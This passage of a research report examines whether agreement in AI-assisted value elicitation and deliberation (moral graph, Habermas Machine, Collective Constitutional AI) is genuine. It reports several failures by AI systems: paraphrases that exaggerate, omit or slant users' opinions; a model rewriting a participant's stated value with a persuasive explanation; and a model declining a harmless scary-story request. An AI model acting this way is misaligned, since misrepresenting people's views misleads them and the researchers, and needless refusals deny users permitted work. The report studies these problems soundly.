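In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to fill in a survey on a clipboard. Half rated general moral principles and half rated issues then in the news, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement).

The statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed statements with the opposite meaning next to the ratings they had already given. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to agree that it should be permitted to. The researchers asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which now had the opposite meaning.

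The participants showed choice blindness, which means failing to notice that one's recorded answer was changed, and often defending the changed answer. They caught only about 47% of the reversals, even counting those who said afterwards that something had felt wrong, and 69% of them accepted at least one. Three raters who read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own stated opinion at least once.

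The participants weren't indifferent to the questions, since the average unnoticed reversal moved their answer by 4.4 points on the 9-point scale. People with firmer answers caught more reversals, but nearly a third of the reversals went unnoticed even when the original answer was a 1 or a 9. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than others.

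Politeness is an unlikely explanation, because correcting an answer was easy. Those who noticed usually said they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and almost nobody suspected the survey. A participant whose values card seems slightly wrong might likewise assume they had explained themselves badly in the chat.

Hall and colleagues did not ask participants to check the text, though. Participants had to explain ratings in their own handwriting, which they had good reason to trust. The chatbot in the moral graph study did ask people whether the card was right, which should have made them more alert. But GPT-4 was unlikely to reverse anyone's view. It was more likely to leave part of it out, as it did with the religious participant's belief about the unborn child, and an omission gives the reader no false sentence to object to.

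### The same trick with AI-written answers

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the method on 50 people from Prolific. Participants read pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one, a kind of judgement that developers use to train language models. Four times per person, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice.

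Participants caught 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 caught none. One person had picked an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer instead, which contained factual errors, this person praised it for "specific and accurate information".

Some participants may have noticed more than they reported. 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine people who never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end. This matters for theories of memory, but it matters little for whether approval shows that a paraphrase is faithful, because someone who notices a mistake and says nothing still counts as approving.

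The 9% is probably much too low for values cards. Participants had no personal stake in the answers, and many of their choices may have been close to arbitrary. They agreed with the preferences already recorded for the same pairs only 56% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. People should know their own values better than that. Still, the two experiments show how much depends on *d*:

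| Share of unfaithful cards that people reject | Unfaithful cards, if people reject 5% of all cards |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 47%, as with the reversed moral opinions | 11% |
| 9%, as with the swapped chatbot answers | 56% |

### Writers who kept the AI version

A values card involves no trick, and participants know that they should check it. The closest parallel is *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026). In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated how far they agreed with each of three political propositions, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph giving their opinion. For each proposition, Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph, and the researchers asked the participant to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

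Writers changed the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. They strictly preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases and their own version in 16%.

About 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. These averages describe texts the writers had accepted, since they include the writers' corrections and leave out cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph. A shift of 4.5 points won't turn a supporter into an opponent, but writers didn't want it. When Röttger and colleagues asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make their political opinions seem more extreme, the average answer was 35 out of 100.

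Writers may not have known that this could happen, so the researchers ran a second study with 669 new writers and showed some of them a warning, once before they edited and again before they chose a version. One warning said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Writers who saw no warning edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and strictly preferred 57.8% of them to their own. None of the warnings reliably changed either figure.

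Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Writers may instead accept some distortion in return for clearer prose. The warnings may also have been too general to help, since a writer can know that AI often exaggerates without knowing whether a particular paragraph does, or which sentence to change. Each group had fewer than 200 writers, with three paragraphs per writer, so the study could have missed an increase in editing of about five percentage points.

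A third study more directly supports the idea of a trade-off. The researchers had a model write several paragraphs, and software picked the one it predicted would be closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of writers who strictly preferred the AI version also fell, from 58.9% to 48.8%. The selected paragraphs made writers seem less clear and less confident than the usual AI versions, which probably explains the drop. So paraphrases that were more faithful in one important respect received less approval, and approval seems to depend partly on how good a text makes its author look.

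### Which way a paraphrase leans

Whether unfaithful paraphrases inflate agreement depends on the direction of the error. Suppose two people stand at 30 and 70 on a scale from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour):

| What the paraphrase does | 30 becomes | 70 becomes | Effect on apparent agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates | 25 | 75 | The two seem further apart |
| Moves people towards neutral | 40 | 60 | The two seem closer together |
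| Moves everyone towards "in favour" | 40 | 80 | The gap stays the same, but someone at 45 now counts as in favour |

The exaggeration that Röttger and colleagues found would make opponents look more divided than they are. But it could still inflate agreement among people who lean the same way, because it hides their doubts. Abdulhai and colleagues found that essays drifted towards neutral when people relied heavily on a language model, which would make opponents' views look closer together.

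There is also evidence that AI rewriting shifts the opinions in a text towards one side. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine language models improve or draft social media posts on contested topics and told them to preserve the meaning of the original text. When Google's Gemma 3 improved posts, it moved them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Models from other companies leaned in largely similar ways, so switching models might not remove the drift.

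Tsirtsis and colleagues describe such a drift with a simple formula. If *x* is the opinion in the original text, the rewritten text expresses

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*,

where *ν* is the position that the model treats as neutral and *m*, a number between 0 and 1, says how much of the original opinion survives. With *m* = 0.8 and *ν* = 70, people at 30 and 70 end up at 38 and 70. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 32, and someone at 46 crosses the midpoint. A model can therefore bring people closer together and move them to one side at the same time. Software scored these posts and nobody asked the original authors to approve the new versions, but the low editing rates in the British study suggest that many would have accepted a small shift.

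The findings on exaggeration and neutrality may differ because the tasks differed. The British writers took a position on a specific proposition, and the model had to argue for it. The essay writers answered an open question about money and happiness. Values cards don't argue for a proposition either, so they seem more likely to drift towards neutrality, or towards a few values that the model favours, than to exaggerate.

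The British study also suggests that an AI paraphrase could inflate agreement through its tone, whatever position is being expressed. The AI versions made writers seem friendlier, more optimistic and less angry, and readers' impressions of different writers became more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities they rated. Opponents would probably find a view easier to endorse in that tone. In a later experiment with 7,996 readers, Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted paragraphs changed readers' opinions by 1.4 points more on a 100-point scale than human ones did. The advantage was about twice as large for paragraphs in which AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and there was no clear advantage where it had changed little. The effect is small, but it suggests that some people could be voting for a card because of how GPT-4 worded it.

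### A description that fits everybody

People can also approve a text that is accurate but not specific to them. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes a classroom experiment in which 39 psychology students took a personality test. A week later, each student got a typed personality sketch with their name on it, but all the sketches were identical. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book. The sketch included "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" and a statement that the reader is sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved.

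Students rated, from 0 to 5, how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. The average rating was about 4.3, and 34 of the 39 students gave a 4 or a 5. When Forer read out the first statement and asked who had something similar, every student raised a hand and the class burst out laughing.

A much larger study found a similar result. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), 2,269 psychology students took a fake test online, and 85% rated its effectiveness above the neutral point. People's readiness to believe such tests is usually called the Barnum effect.

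Forer explains that people accept general statements about themselves because almost everyone has almost every trait to some degree. People differ in how strong each trait is and how it compares with their other traits, so a statement that mentions a trait without saying how much of it a person has will be true of nearly everybody. Readers rarely notice this, because they know their own doubts and worries far better than other people's.

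Most people care about curiosity, honesty and family. They differ mainly in what they would give up for each, and a values card doesn't record that. Two people with opposite priorities could therefore truthfully approve the same card.

People agree even more readily when a description flatters them. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 238 people made-up predictions about their future investments. People who got good news found the predictions more valid and more personal than people who got bad news. Forer's students were more selective about the less welcome statements in his sketch. Only 12 of the 39 accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic, while 38 accepted that they sometimes doubted their decisions.

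These differences show that asking about each statement reveals more than asking about the whole sketch. The least convinced student accepted only 5 of the 13 statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the personality test a 4. Across the class, students' ratings of the test were not significantly related to how many statements they accepted. This is a reason to be cautious about the 89.1% of moral graph participants who felt well represented by the process, since people can approve of a method without finding its results especially accurate. In the published interview, the chatbot also asked about the card as a whole. Asking about each item would have been a better check, but not a complete one, because Forer's students still accepted about 10 of the 13 statements on average.

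### When a paraphrase says it better

Defenders of values cards can reply that a good paraphrase should differ from the original, because people often express themselves badly. A friend who says "so what you really mind is that nobody asked you" may be right. When British writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own, they said in 52% of cases that it reflected their opinion better. It would be odd to treat all of those judgments as mistaken.

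A study by Yun and colleagues is good evidence that people don't approve just any paraphrase a model writes in their name. A language model answered questions in the voice of each of the 20 participants, who then rated the answers from 1 to 6 without knowing how the model had produced them. On personal questions that the participants had chosen themselves, answers based on their own chats averaged 4.83, while answers from a persona designed to hold the opposite values averaged 2.27.

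But answers based on randomly chosen values averaged 3.70, slightly above the middle of the scale. Some participants said they gave middling scores because these answers were nice or general. People in this small group could easily recognise answers based on the opposite of their values, but they were less decisive about pleasant answers based on random values. In the moral graph study, a card describing someone else's agreeable values is a bigger risk than one describing the opposite of the participant's values.

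In the same project, clarification was sometimes hard to tell from substitution. Five of the 20 participants thought that a chart of their values inferred by the model represented them better than one based on their own questionnaire. One of them realised that she had misread some of the questions, which was a real clarification because she could point to the mistake. Another participant had rated the importance of national security 5 out of 6, while the model, answering on his behalf, gave it a 2, with the explanation that he didn't really think about it. He decided that this was true. But the model had based its answer on the subject never coming up in his chats, which is weak evidence that he didn't care about it. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he held because the explanation was fluent.

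Asking him again a month later wouldn't show whether the paraphrase was faithful, since substituted views can last. Wu cites research in which people changed how they intended to vote after their political answers were secretly reversed. Testing people with altered cards would show how often they reject wrong ones, but not whether a card that goes beyond someone's words is an insight or an invention.

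A better test is whether the card helps others predict judgements the person made before the chat. Suppose a parent says that children need discipline, and GPT-4 writes on the card that the parent cares about children keeping their promises. If this clarifies what the parent meant, people who read the card should be better than people who read the parent's original words at guessing whether the parent would punish a child for neglecting a chore the child never agreed to do. If GPT-4 substituted a value of its own, those who read the card should do no better, and perhaps worse.

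Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' impressions of the writers, such as how confident the writers were, with the writers' own answers to the same questions. The AI paraphrases that writers approved made readers' impressions less accurate. If the models had mostly brought out what writers meant, the impressions should have become more accurate. Self-reports can be wrong too, though, and a political paragraph is a different kind of text from a values card.

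## Group statements and statement voting: the Habermas Machine and Collective Constitutional AI

A values card restates one person's view, so that person can check it against what they meant. Two other projects looked for agreement on statements that represent many people's views. A language model writes these statements in the Habermas Machine, while participants in Collective Constitutional AI wrote them and voted on one another's, with no model rewording them.

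### How the Habermas Machine drafts a group statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine, a system they built at Google DeepMind. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. In total, 5,734 UK residents took part.

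A group usually has five members, who never talk to each other. Each member rates their position on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and privately writes a short opinion with reasons. One language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from these opinions. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates. The researchers trained it on earlier participants' rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers statement A to statement B is

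P(A over B) = 1/(1 + *e*^(*r*_B − *r*_A)),

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores that the model gives the two statements for that person. If A leads by one point, the person should prefer it about 73% of the time. Software combines the predicted rankings with a ranked-choice voting rule and keeps the winner.

The group ranks several statements produced this way. Members then write critiques of the top-ranked statement, the models produce revised statements, and the group ranks those too. After discussing three questions, which takes about an hour, everyone rates their positions again.

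A statement reaches the group only after it has beaten others on predicted approval. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay by the same team, reports that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed. If the candidates' appeal follows a bell curve, the best of 16 is on average about 1.8 standard deviations more appealing than a typical one. Selecting by predictions that correlate only 0.5 with people's real preferences would still capture half of that gain. But a statement can appeal to everyone either because it captures what they share or because it leaves out what divides them, and the predicted rankings don't distinguish between the two.

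### What the control experiments rule out

In one experiment, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups from 439 people and randomly made one person in each group the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. Yes-saying can't explain this preference, because someone who likes both statements still has to rank one above the other.

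The mediators weren't professionals, though, and the result partly reflects how well the statements were written. The machine's statements averaged 126 words, against 105 for the mediators', but people still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. A separate group of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. The raters detected no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

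A further 1,692 people in 349 groups went through the full procedure, and they preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have done so because it came later, or because they had put effort into the critiques. The researchers therefore had 245 new participants write critiques and then rank statements, only some of which took the critiques into account. People still preferred the ones that used their critiques. A participant may like a statement because they recognise their own complaint in it, which is a sign that they feel heard but not necessarily that they agree with the rest.

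The change in people's positions is closer to what this report calls convergence. The researchers measured group agreement as the share of members on one side of the issue minus the share on the other, and it rose by an average of about eight percentage points. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five groups. In one of the three main cohorts, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

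Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their group agreement didn't change. This control makes it unlikely that the rise came from answering the same question twice, from tiredness or from learning what others think. Yes-saying could explain the rise only if it increased during the mediated sessions but not the others, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

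The control does less to rule out conformity and demand effects. Members who read a text presented as the group's opinion see where the group has supposedly settled, and a cooperative member might adjust their rating to fit. People in the comparison group never saw such a text. Tessler and colleagues found that the more strongly a participant endorsed the final statement, the more their position moved towards those of the others. That could mean good statements persuade people, but it could also mean that agreeable people both endorse statements more strongly and move more.

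In an exploratory analysis of the experiment with human mediators, positions converged to a similar degree in rounds where the group had preferred the human's statement, so persuasive AI prose probably doesn't fully explain the convergence.

The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people, in which every group discussed the same nine questions. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%. Positions on Brexit didn't change. Many separate groups could shift in the same direction because they all came across the same good arguments, or because the model that wrote for all of them was slanted.

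To test for a slant, the researchers checked whether opinions moved further towards "agree" in groups whose statements leaned that way. The estimated effect was positive but not statistically significant (0.11, standard error 0.07). According to the paper's summary, biases in the AI did not cause the shifts, but the test supports only the weaker conclusion that a large effect is unlikely and a modest one remains possible. The assembly also had no comparison group that deliberated without the machine.

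### Endorsing a statement without agreeing on the issue

Suppose three members of a group want to lower the voting age and two don't. The machine writes:

> We all want young people to have a say in decisions that affect them. Some of us think this requires a vote at 16, while others would prefer better civic education first.

All five can sincerely endorse this, because it describes their disagreement accurately. Endorsement is 100%, while the group is still split three to two.

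Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because they see it as the outcome of a fair process, even if it doesn't entirely match their own view. The later essay defines common ground as things people accept for the purposes of a conversation "without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs". By that definition, the machine can succeed without any convergence of values, so evidence of convergence should come from the position ratings, not the endorsement ratings.

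In the survey after each round, participants reported in 60.3% of cases that their view had not changed. In 66.6%, they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. These shares add up to 126.9%, so in at least 26.9% of cases participants must have preferred the group statement without reporting a change of view. Some had probably found a better expression of what they already thought. Others may have accepted a broad text in which most people could recognise themselves, as Forer's students did with their identical personality sketches.

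Critics object to the aim as well as the measurements. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that optimising statements for agreement may produce only "the illusion of consensus". Sætra points out that the researchers didn't measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another, and worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they think a machine is neutral. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) adds that the design gives too much importance to agreement and limits people to writing and rating opinions in private.

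The team replies in its essay that common ground can include a clear account of what a group disagrees about, which gives later negotiations or votes a starting point. Privacy also helps, because people who never meet have less reason to hide an unpopular view. In the team's surveys, participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. The team accepts that trust and empathy may be lost, and leaves open how much they matter for reaching lasting agreement.

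Sætra is right that endorsement alone could hide an unresolved conflict, but the change in positions shows that the machine does more than find wording everyone can endorse. The concern about perceived neutrality remains open. Researchers could test it by showing everyone the same statement and telling a random half that a person wrote it.

The risk of empty agreement probably grows with the size of the group. If each member has a 5% chance of objecting to any definite claim, a statement with three such claims has a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) of passing a group of five without objection, and practically no chance with 100 people. A statement with no definite claims passes every time. The ranked-choice rule doesn't require unanimity, so the pressure towards empty statements is weaker in practice, but the essay warns that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements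 that say little of substance".

### Whose opinions a summary leaves out

A summary that leaves out the views of one person in ten can still have a 90% approval rate. Researchers need to check how well a summary represents each person, not just how many people approve of it, to find out whether minority views are especially likely to be left out.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a dataset of people's opinions and ratings of AI summaries. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary, partly on how well it represented that opinion. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to judge summaries from 18 language models.

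To study minorities more closely, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Participants said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented those who said yes less well than those who said no. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. Given how the researchers rescaled the ratings, 0.08 equals about 0.6 points on the five-point scale participants used.

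People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so the researchers also used software to identify opinions with unusual content. With this method, the average gaps were 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI, even though the two methods mostly picked out different people. When the researchers chose a "minority" of the same size at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, which shows that the larger gaps don't come merely from comparing a small group with a large one.

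The random control can't rule out a bias in the judge. The judge's scores matched people's ratings far better than those of general-purpose models did, but the correlation was still only about 0.48. If the judge has trouble recognising an unusual or hesitant opinion in a summary, it would produce a gap even if the summary were fair.

These results differ from those for the Habermas Machine. Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to estimate each opinion's weight in a group statement. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their weight rose from 0.29 in the initial statements to 0.36 after the critiques. But the machine used models trained for the task and worked with up to five opinions, and dissenters could object. The summaries in the minority test each covered 1,000 opinions, and nobody could ask for a correction. The critique round may therefore be the machine's most useful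 protection. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue for AI-assisted deliberation but accept that model-written summaries often under-represent minority views.

A newer system worsens the paraphrase problem because models write the individual opinions too. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. An agent interviews its user, stores what it learns and can later join discussions on its own. On a scale where identical texts score 1, opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase.

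Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who take the time for an interview may differ from the rest. Still, the comparison suggests that a model can make people's opinions look alike before anyone drafts a group statement. Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement. No method was best at both representing the participants and giving policymakers something to act on, which fits the concern about bland agreement.

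### Voting on other people's sentences

Collective Constitutional AI avoids model-written text when people express agreement. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. They used Polis (pol.is), which the moral graph researchers later used for their comparison groups. Participants saw short statements such as "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive" and voted agree, disagree or pass. After casting at least 30 votes, they could add their own statements.

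In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report that 1,002 people submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered irrelevant or offensive, which left 275. If all the votes had gone to these, each would have had about 139 on average, giving a margin of error of about eight percentage points on an evenly divided statement. The moral graph had only about 15 votes per edge, which gives a much larger margin of error.

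The statements were one-sided, and nobody randomly replaced them with their opposites. Yes-saying could therefore have raised the number of agree votes, but probably not by enough to explain the results. To describe how divided people were, the researchers calculated

polarization = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|.

The median was 0.25. Without pass votes, that is a split of about 87.5% to 12.5% on the typical statement. For yes-saying alone to produce that split in an evenly divided public, three quarters of participants would have to agree with anything.

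Participants also clearly rejected some statements, including "AI should have emotion" and "AI should be an ordained minister". These rejections would be hard to explain if many participants approved of whatever they read.

The researchers selected statements using a stricter measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants by voting pattern, in this case into two groups. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the two groups' estimated probabilities of an agree vote. The average score was 0.64, and a statement needed about 0.723 to be included, which means 85% agreement in each group if both agreed equally. If 14.7% of participants were yes-sayers, the highest average in the experiments on political news, about 82% of the others would still sincerely support the statement.

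The measure protects a smaller group from being outvoted, but the two groups were based on how people voted on the statements, not on party membership. High consensus between the groups is therefore not direct evidence that Republicans and Democrats agree.

### How opposing statements fared

The researchers started the process with 21 statements of their own, including two that conflict. One was that the AI should put the collective or common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed for lack of consensus between the groups.

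This is reassuring, because a process that let through both statements would have been worthless as a test of agreement. But we can't tell from this result how common yes-saying was. Someone who wants a balance can reasonably reject both statements, but it is hard to sincerely agree with both. Huang and colleagues released the anonymised votes, so other researchers could count the people who did.

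These two failed statements both rank one value above another, which also suggests that agreement ends when people have to choose between values. Most of the successful statements mention one good thing but not what should be sacrificed for it. The researchers had tagged eight of their 21 initial statements as potentially controversial, including ones about free speech, marginalised communities and historical injustice. Of these eight, only the one about conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart in the final list, compared with at least nine of the other 13. The process found many rules that people share, but mostly on matters where few people would have expected a dispute.

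### From statements to principles

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as 75 principles for training a language model. They did this by hand, so any distortion came from people rather than a model. Some changes were slight, such as rewording "AI should be respectful" as "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Merging is riskier, because nobody voted on the merged text. Three statements that all asked for kindness, but each left out at least one of honesty, helpfulness and objectivity, became one principle that asks for all four qualities. If 85% of people accept each of three statements, the share who accept all three could be anywhere from 55% to 85%, depending on whether the same people object each time. Anthropic's own account of the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, describes these steps as judgement calls. It also mentions an alternative that would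 have avoided rewording, a fixed template asking for the response most consistent with a participant's statement.

A short principle can also mean something voters didn't have in mind. One of the 75 principles is to choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked a model trained on the public's principles for a very scary story about death, it declined, while a model trained on Anthropic's own principles told one. Many people who dislike the idea of a scary AI would probably still want it to write a ghost story on request.

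Huang and colleagues note that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Even if most people agree that a chatbot should be kind and that it should be honest, that doesn't settle how it should respond to a bad poem. To learn whether people share a view on such cases, researchers would have to ask them about the conflict itself.

The table compares how exposed the three designs are to each artifact.

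| Artifact | Moral graph | Habermas Machine | Collective Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-saying | Possible on every story | Possible in endorsement ratings, but unlikely to explain rankings or changed positions | Possible on every statement, but too weak to explain the typical result |
| Text that suggests an answer | Strong, since each story argues for one value | Moderate, since each statement presents a group view | Weak, since statements are one-sided but give no arguments |
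| Wish to please the researchers | Probably small | Possible in changed positions | Probably small |
| Model-written paraphrase | In cards and stories | In group statements, with one round of critiques | None before the vote; researchers edited statements afterwards |
| Wording too vague to divide people | Likely on some cards | Possible, especially in large groups | Likely, since few successful statements set priorities |

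## Who answers: crowdworkers, opt-in panels and representative samples

An agreement rate depends on who answers as well as on what researchers ask. Klingefjord and colleagues call their 500 participants a representative sample of Americans, meaning that the group matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take studies for pay.

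People in an opt-in sample volunteer to take part. For a probability-based panel, the organisers pick addresses or phone numbers at random and invite the people they reach. Pew Research Center (2023) points out that only the invitation is random, since nobody knows how likely a selected person is to join. Even so, Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) found opt-in samples about half as accurate as probability-based panels.

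An opt-in sample can hide a real disagreement if the people most likely to disagree never sign up. It can also make people appear to agree when they don't, if those who sign up answer carelessly, lie about themselves or try too hard to be helpful. Quotas for age, sex and party help only with the first problem, and they leave much of it unsolved.

### The right number of Republicans, but which ones?

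Suppose that 40% of Republicans are devout, and that 30% of the devout and 80% of the rest think value B is wiser than value A. Then 60% of all Republicans favour B. If only 15% of the Republicans on Prolific are devout, about 72.5% of the Republicans in a sample drawn there would favour B, even if the sample had the right number of Republicans. If 75% of Democrats also favour B, the sample would show a gap of about 2.5 points between the parties, when the real gap is 15.

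These numbers are invented, but Prolific's members do differ from the public in ways that such quotas miss. *Are we measuring loneliness in the same way in men and women* reports that the company first recruited members through social media, flyers on university campuses and paid referrals, and later mainly by word of mouth. In that study's Prolific sample, which was matched to British adults on age and gender, 289 of the 498 participants (58%) had at least a bachelor's degree, a much higher share than among all British adults. *Hybrid Panels* (2026), which surveyed Germans through Prolific, warns that its participants are likely to be young, left-leaning and highly educated.

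Online samples can also differ from the public in their attitudes to technology. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,500 Prolific members in the United States, Britain and Canada in July 2026, and about 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly. Someone who distrusts chatbots can decline to spend fifteen minutes discussing their values with one, and a person of the same age, sex and party who doesn't mind will fill their place in the quota. Personality also seems to affect who agrees to answer online surveys, according to a University of Michigan article.

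The moral graph study's quotas also applied only to the 500 participants as a whole. The software picked stories close to each participant's own card, so the fifteen or so votes on an edge came from people who had already expressed a similar value. For example, a story that ended with "Faith-anchored personal growth" probably went mostly to people who had talked about faith in their interviews.

People who have thought about faith are better placed to judge a story about it, which is a reason to show it to them. But an atheist who would have rejected the card probably never saw the story. Agreement on an edge is therefore agreement among people with similar concerns, even if the full sample matches the country perfectly.

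### What fraudulent participants do to yes/no questions

In Pew's 2023 comparison, 8% of opt-in participants said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, many of which were about uncommon characteristics, compared with 1% to 2% of participants in the probability-based panels. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a larger test with 11,114 opt-in participants from the Lucid marketplace, 10% of whom said they had visited the International Space Station. After Mercer removed the 18% who gave at least one such near-impossible answer, the share who said yes to almost everything fell from 7% to 1%.

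These people also tended to claim that they had voted for the winner. Those who said yes to 10 or more questions favoured Donald Trump by 30 points when asked about the 2024 election. In Pew's earlier study, people who answered this way favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points when asked about 2020. Their stated politics may therefore mean very little, but a quota based on stated politics will still count them as Republicans or Democrats.

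Respondents who say yes to every story make the two parties look more alike, but if they made up 8% of each party, they would narrow a 20-point gap only to about 18 points.

Checking participants' identities can make the data worse. Mercer asked participants for their names and addresses to look them up in voter records. Of those who agreed, 12% said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 3% of those who refused. Keeping only people with a matching record therefore removed many careful participants who valued their privacy. It also kept some bogus ones, who may have given somebody else's details.

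The same survey shows how much the order of answers affects inattentive people's choices. Across 13 questions, an answer was on average 7 points more popular when it was listed first than when Mercer reversed the order and it came last. If "yes" or "wiser" came first in the moral graph study, that may have added a few points to every story's approval.

### Prolific's careful but unusual members

Lucid is a poor guide to Prolific, though. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) compared five sources of participants. People on Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely than students or people recruited through Mechanical Turk or Qualtrics to pass attention checks, follow instructions and remember what they had read.

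*Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* likewise found that Prolific participants consistently gave the most attentive and reliable answers. Mechanical Turk participants did reasonably well on common attention checks, but most failed a less familiar one, perhaps because experienced workers have learned to spot the common ones.

In the most useful comparison, *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, Stagnaro and colleagues (2024) surveyed 13,053 people and found that samples with demographic quotas resembled the public more closely but often produced less careful answers. According to an online summary of the study, Prolific was in the top group for answer quality, Forthright in the middle and Lucid at the bottom. But Lucid and Forthright came closest to matching the American public.

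Cruz and colleagues measured 4.9 points of yes-saying on Forthright. The moral graph study used Prolific, where Stagnaro and colleagues found better answer quality than on Forthright, so 4.9 points is probably a better guess for that study than the 14.7 points from Lucid. It is still a guess, because Stagnaro and colleagues measured attention, effort and honesty rather than yes-saying.

The mix of people is the bigger worry. According to the summary, Republicans' answers in all nine samples differed more from a national benchmark survey than other respondents' answers did, particularly on gun control. If the Republicans who join such platforms are more moderate than Republicans in general, a study that recruits them will overstate agreement between the parties.

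Stagnaro and colleagues also repeated a well-known experiment in which Americans are more willing to spend money on "the poor" than on "welfare". The wording had its usual effect in every sample, but differences in that effect by party, race and age appeared only in the more representative samples. Weighting the other samples to match the population did not reveal these differences. A study of agreement across the political divide could likewise get the overall result right but miss differences between groups.

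Prolific members can also be very experienced. Sehgal and colleagues obtained the records of 408 members, who had averaged almost 1,750 submissions each in just over three years. People with so much practice probably read instructions well and may be good at guessing what a researcher hopes to find. But they seldom change their answers to fit such guesses, judging by the evidence from Woodley and colleagues, who also recruited from Prolific.

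### When a language model gives the answers

A participant can also paste a question into ChatGPT and submit its reply. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely, partly because some count people who have ever done it and others count individual answers.

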